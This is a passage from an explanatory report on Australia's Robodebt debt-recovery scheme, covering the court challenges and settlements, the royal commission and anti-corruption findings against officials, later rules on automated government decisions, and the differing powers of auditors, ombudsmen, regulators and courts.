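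Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato then brought a similar case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month, more than four years after the scheme began.

According to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts, and paid a further A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025, after evidence emerged about what officials had known, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The two payments, funded by taxpayers rather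 than the officials, would come to about A$1,350 for each of the 433,000 people if spread evenly, on top of their refunds.

### What happened to the officials

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, who led it, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. She referred several people to other bodies, because a royal commission cannot punish anyone.

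The Australian Public Service Commission, which handles breaches of officials' code of conduct, found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. The available sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, but they applied only to people still in the public service, and the most senior people had already left.

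The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) initially refused to investigate the six people referred to it. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its reasons, which were that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction or provide a remedy. After criticism of how the commission made that decision, the former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle reconsidered it and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest. The commission held its hearings in private, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

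NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated Robodebt as social services minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed departmental shortcomings for Morrison not realising that the advice he received was misleading.

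The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It judged that the admissible evidence was not enough to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Investigators who compel testimony can learn how a scheme went wrong, but they may get little evidence that prosecutors can use.

Both findings concern deception, which is a narrow basis for holding officials responsible. It excludes an official who honestly approved an unlawful calculation or never asked whether it was lawful. The code of conduct can cover carelessness, so it suits most errors better. The code would be more effective if the public service commissioner could still fine officials after they left.

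### Australia's rules since Robodebt

The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. No general law appears to have followed by early October.

Parliament was meanwhile considering bills both to strengthen human control over automated decisions and to expand automation. A compulsory aged-care tool introduced in November 2025 classifies people's eligibility for funding, and the assessors who collect the information cannot override it. The health department had received 834 requests to review the tool's results. The Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not yet passed it. A separate government bill would let computers make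 disability-support decisions that call for discretion or judgement.

Agencies already have to publish information about how they make decisions. Sparke Helmore's *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* explains that the information commissioner considers section 8(2) of the Act to cover their use of automation. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the commissioner's office (OAIC) examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four, or 17%, disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Some of the other 19 may not have used their authority, so the figure does not prove that they were hiding anything, but the public could not tell which agencies were using automation. None of the 23 published a policy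 on its use.

The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 imposes a firmer duty from 10 December 2026. Agencies and many businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also applies when a program does something closely connected to a decision that a person makes, so it could cover a fraud score. The commissioner's office has been consulting on how much detail to require, according to techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*. Claimants still won't be able to learn from a general privacy policy whether a model selected their case.

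### What each overseer can do

Overseers differ greatly in their powers. The table gives the usual position, although details vary by country.

| Overseer | Obtain documents | Order correction | Impose penalties | Stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Yes | No, can only recommend | No | No |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Usually can only recommend | No | No |
| Data protection regulator | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, if it breaks data protection law |
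| Court | Yes, if relevant to a case | Yes | Can award damages | Yes, if it is unlawful |
| Legislature | Can demand papers and witnesses | By changing the law | Rarely | By changing the law or cutting funds |

A right to documents is of little use if an agency ignores it. GAO spent 18 months auditing how members of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used the computer systems of six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that two agencies did not respond to GAO's questions about access and the other four gave incomplete answers. One agency's lawyer claimed GAO had no authority to do an audit requested by a committee's senior opposition member. GAO insists it has a legal right to the information. It can sue for records but has rarely done so.

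Ombudsmen can look at a whole scheme when individual complaints reveal a pattern, so they are well placed to spot a faulty model early. But they also depend on honest answers, as Wilson's conduct in 2017 shows. If the Australian ombudsman had known the full contents of the 2014 legal advice, he might have challenged the averaging two years before the courts did. An ombudsman investigating such a scheme should ask for the original legal advice and test results rather than rely on officials' summaries.

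Data protection regulators have the widest formal powers, but fining a public body, as the Dutch regulator did, only moves money within the public sector. Britain's regulator has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies since 2022, partly because a fine can take money from services people need. An order to stop using a model, or to retest it by a set date, avoids that problem and is more likely to protect future claimants.

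Courts can stop a system, award damages and set a rule for later cases, but an agency can sometimes avoid a ruling by conceding to the person who brought the case. In Masterton's case, the agency cancelled the debt before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful. Sweden's regulator similarly closed its inquiry once the benefits agency had stopped using the model. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by continuing a case when the same system has been used on many other people, who may still be owed money.
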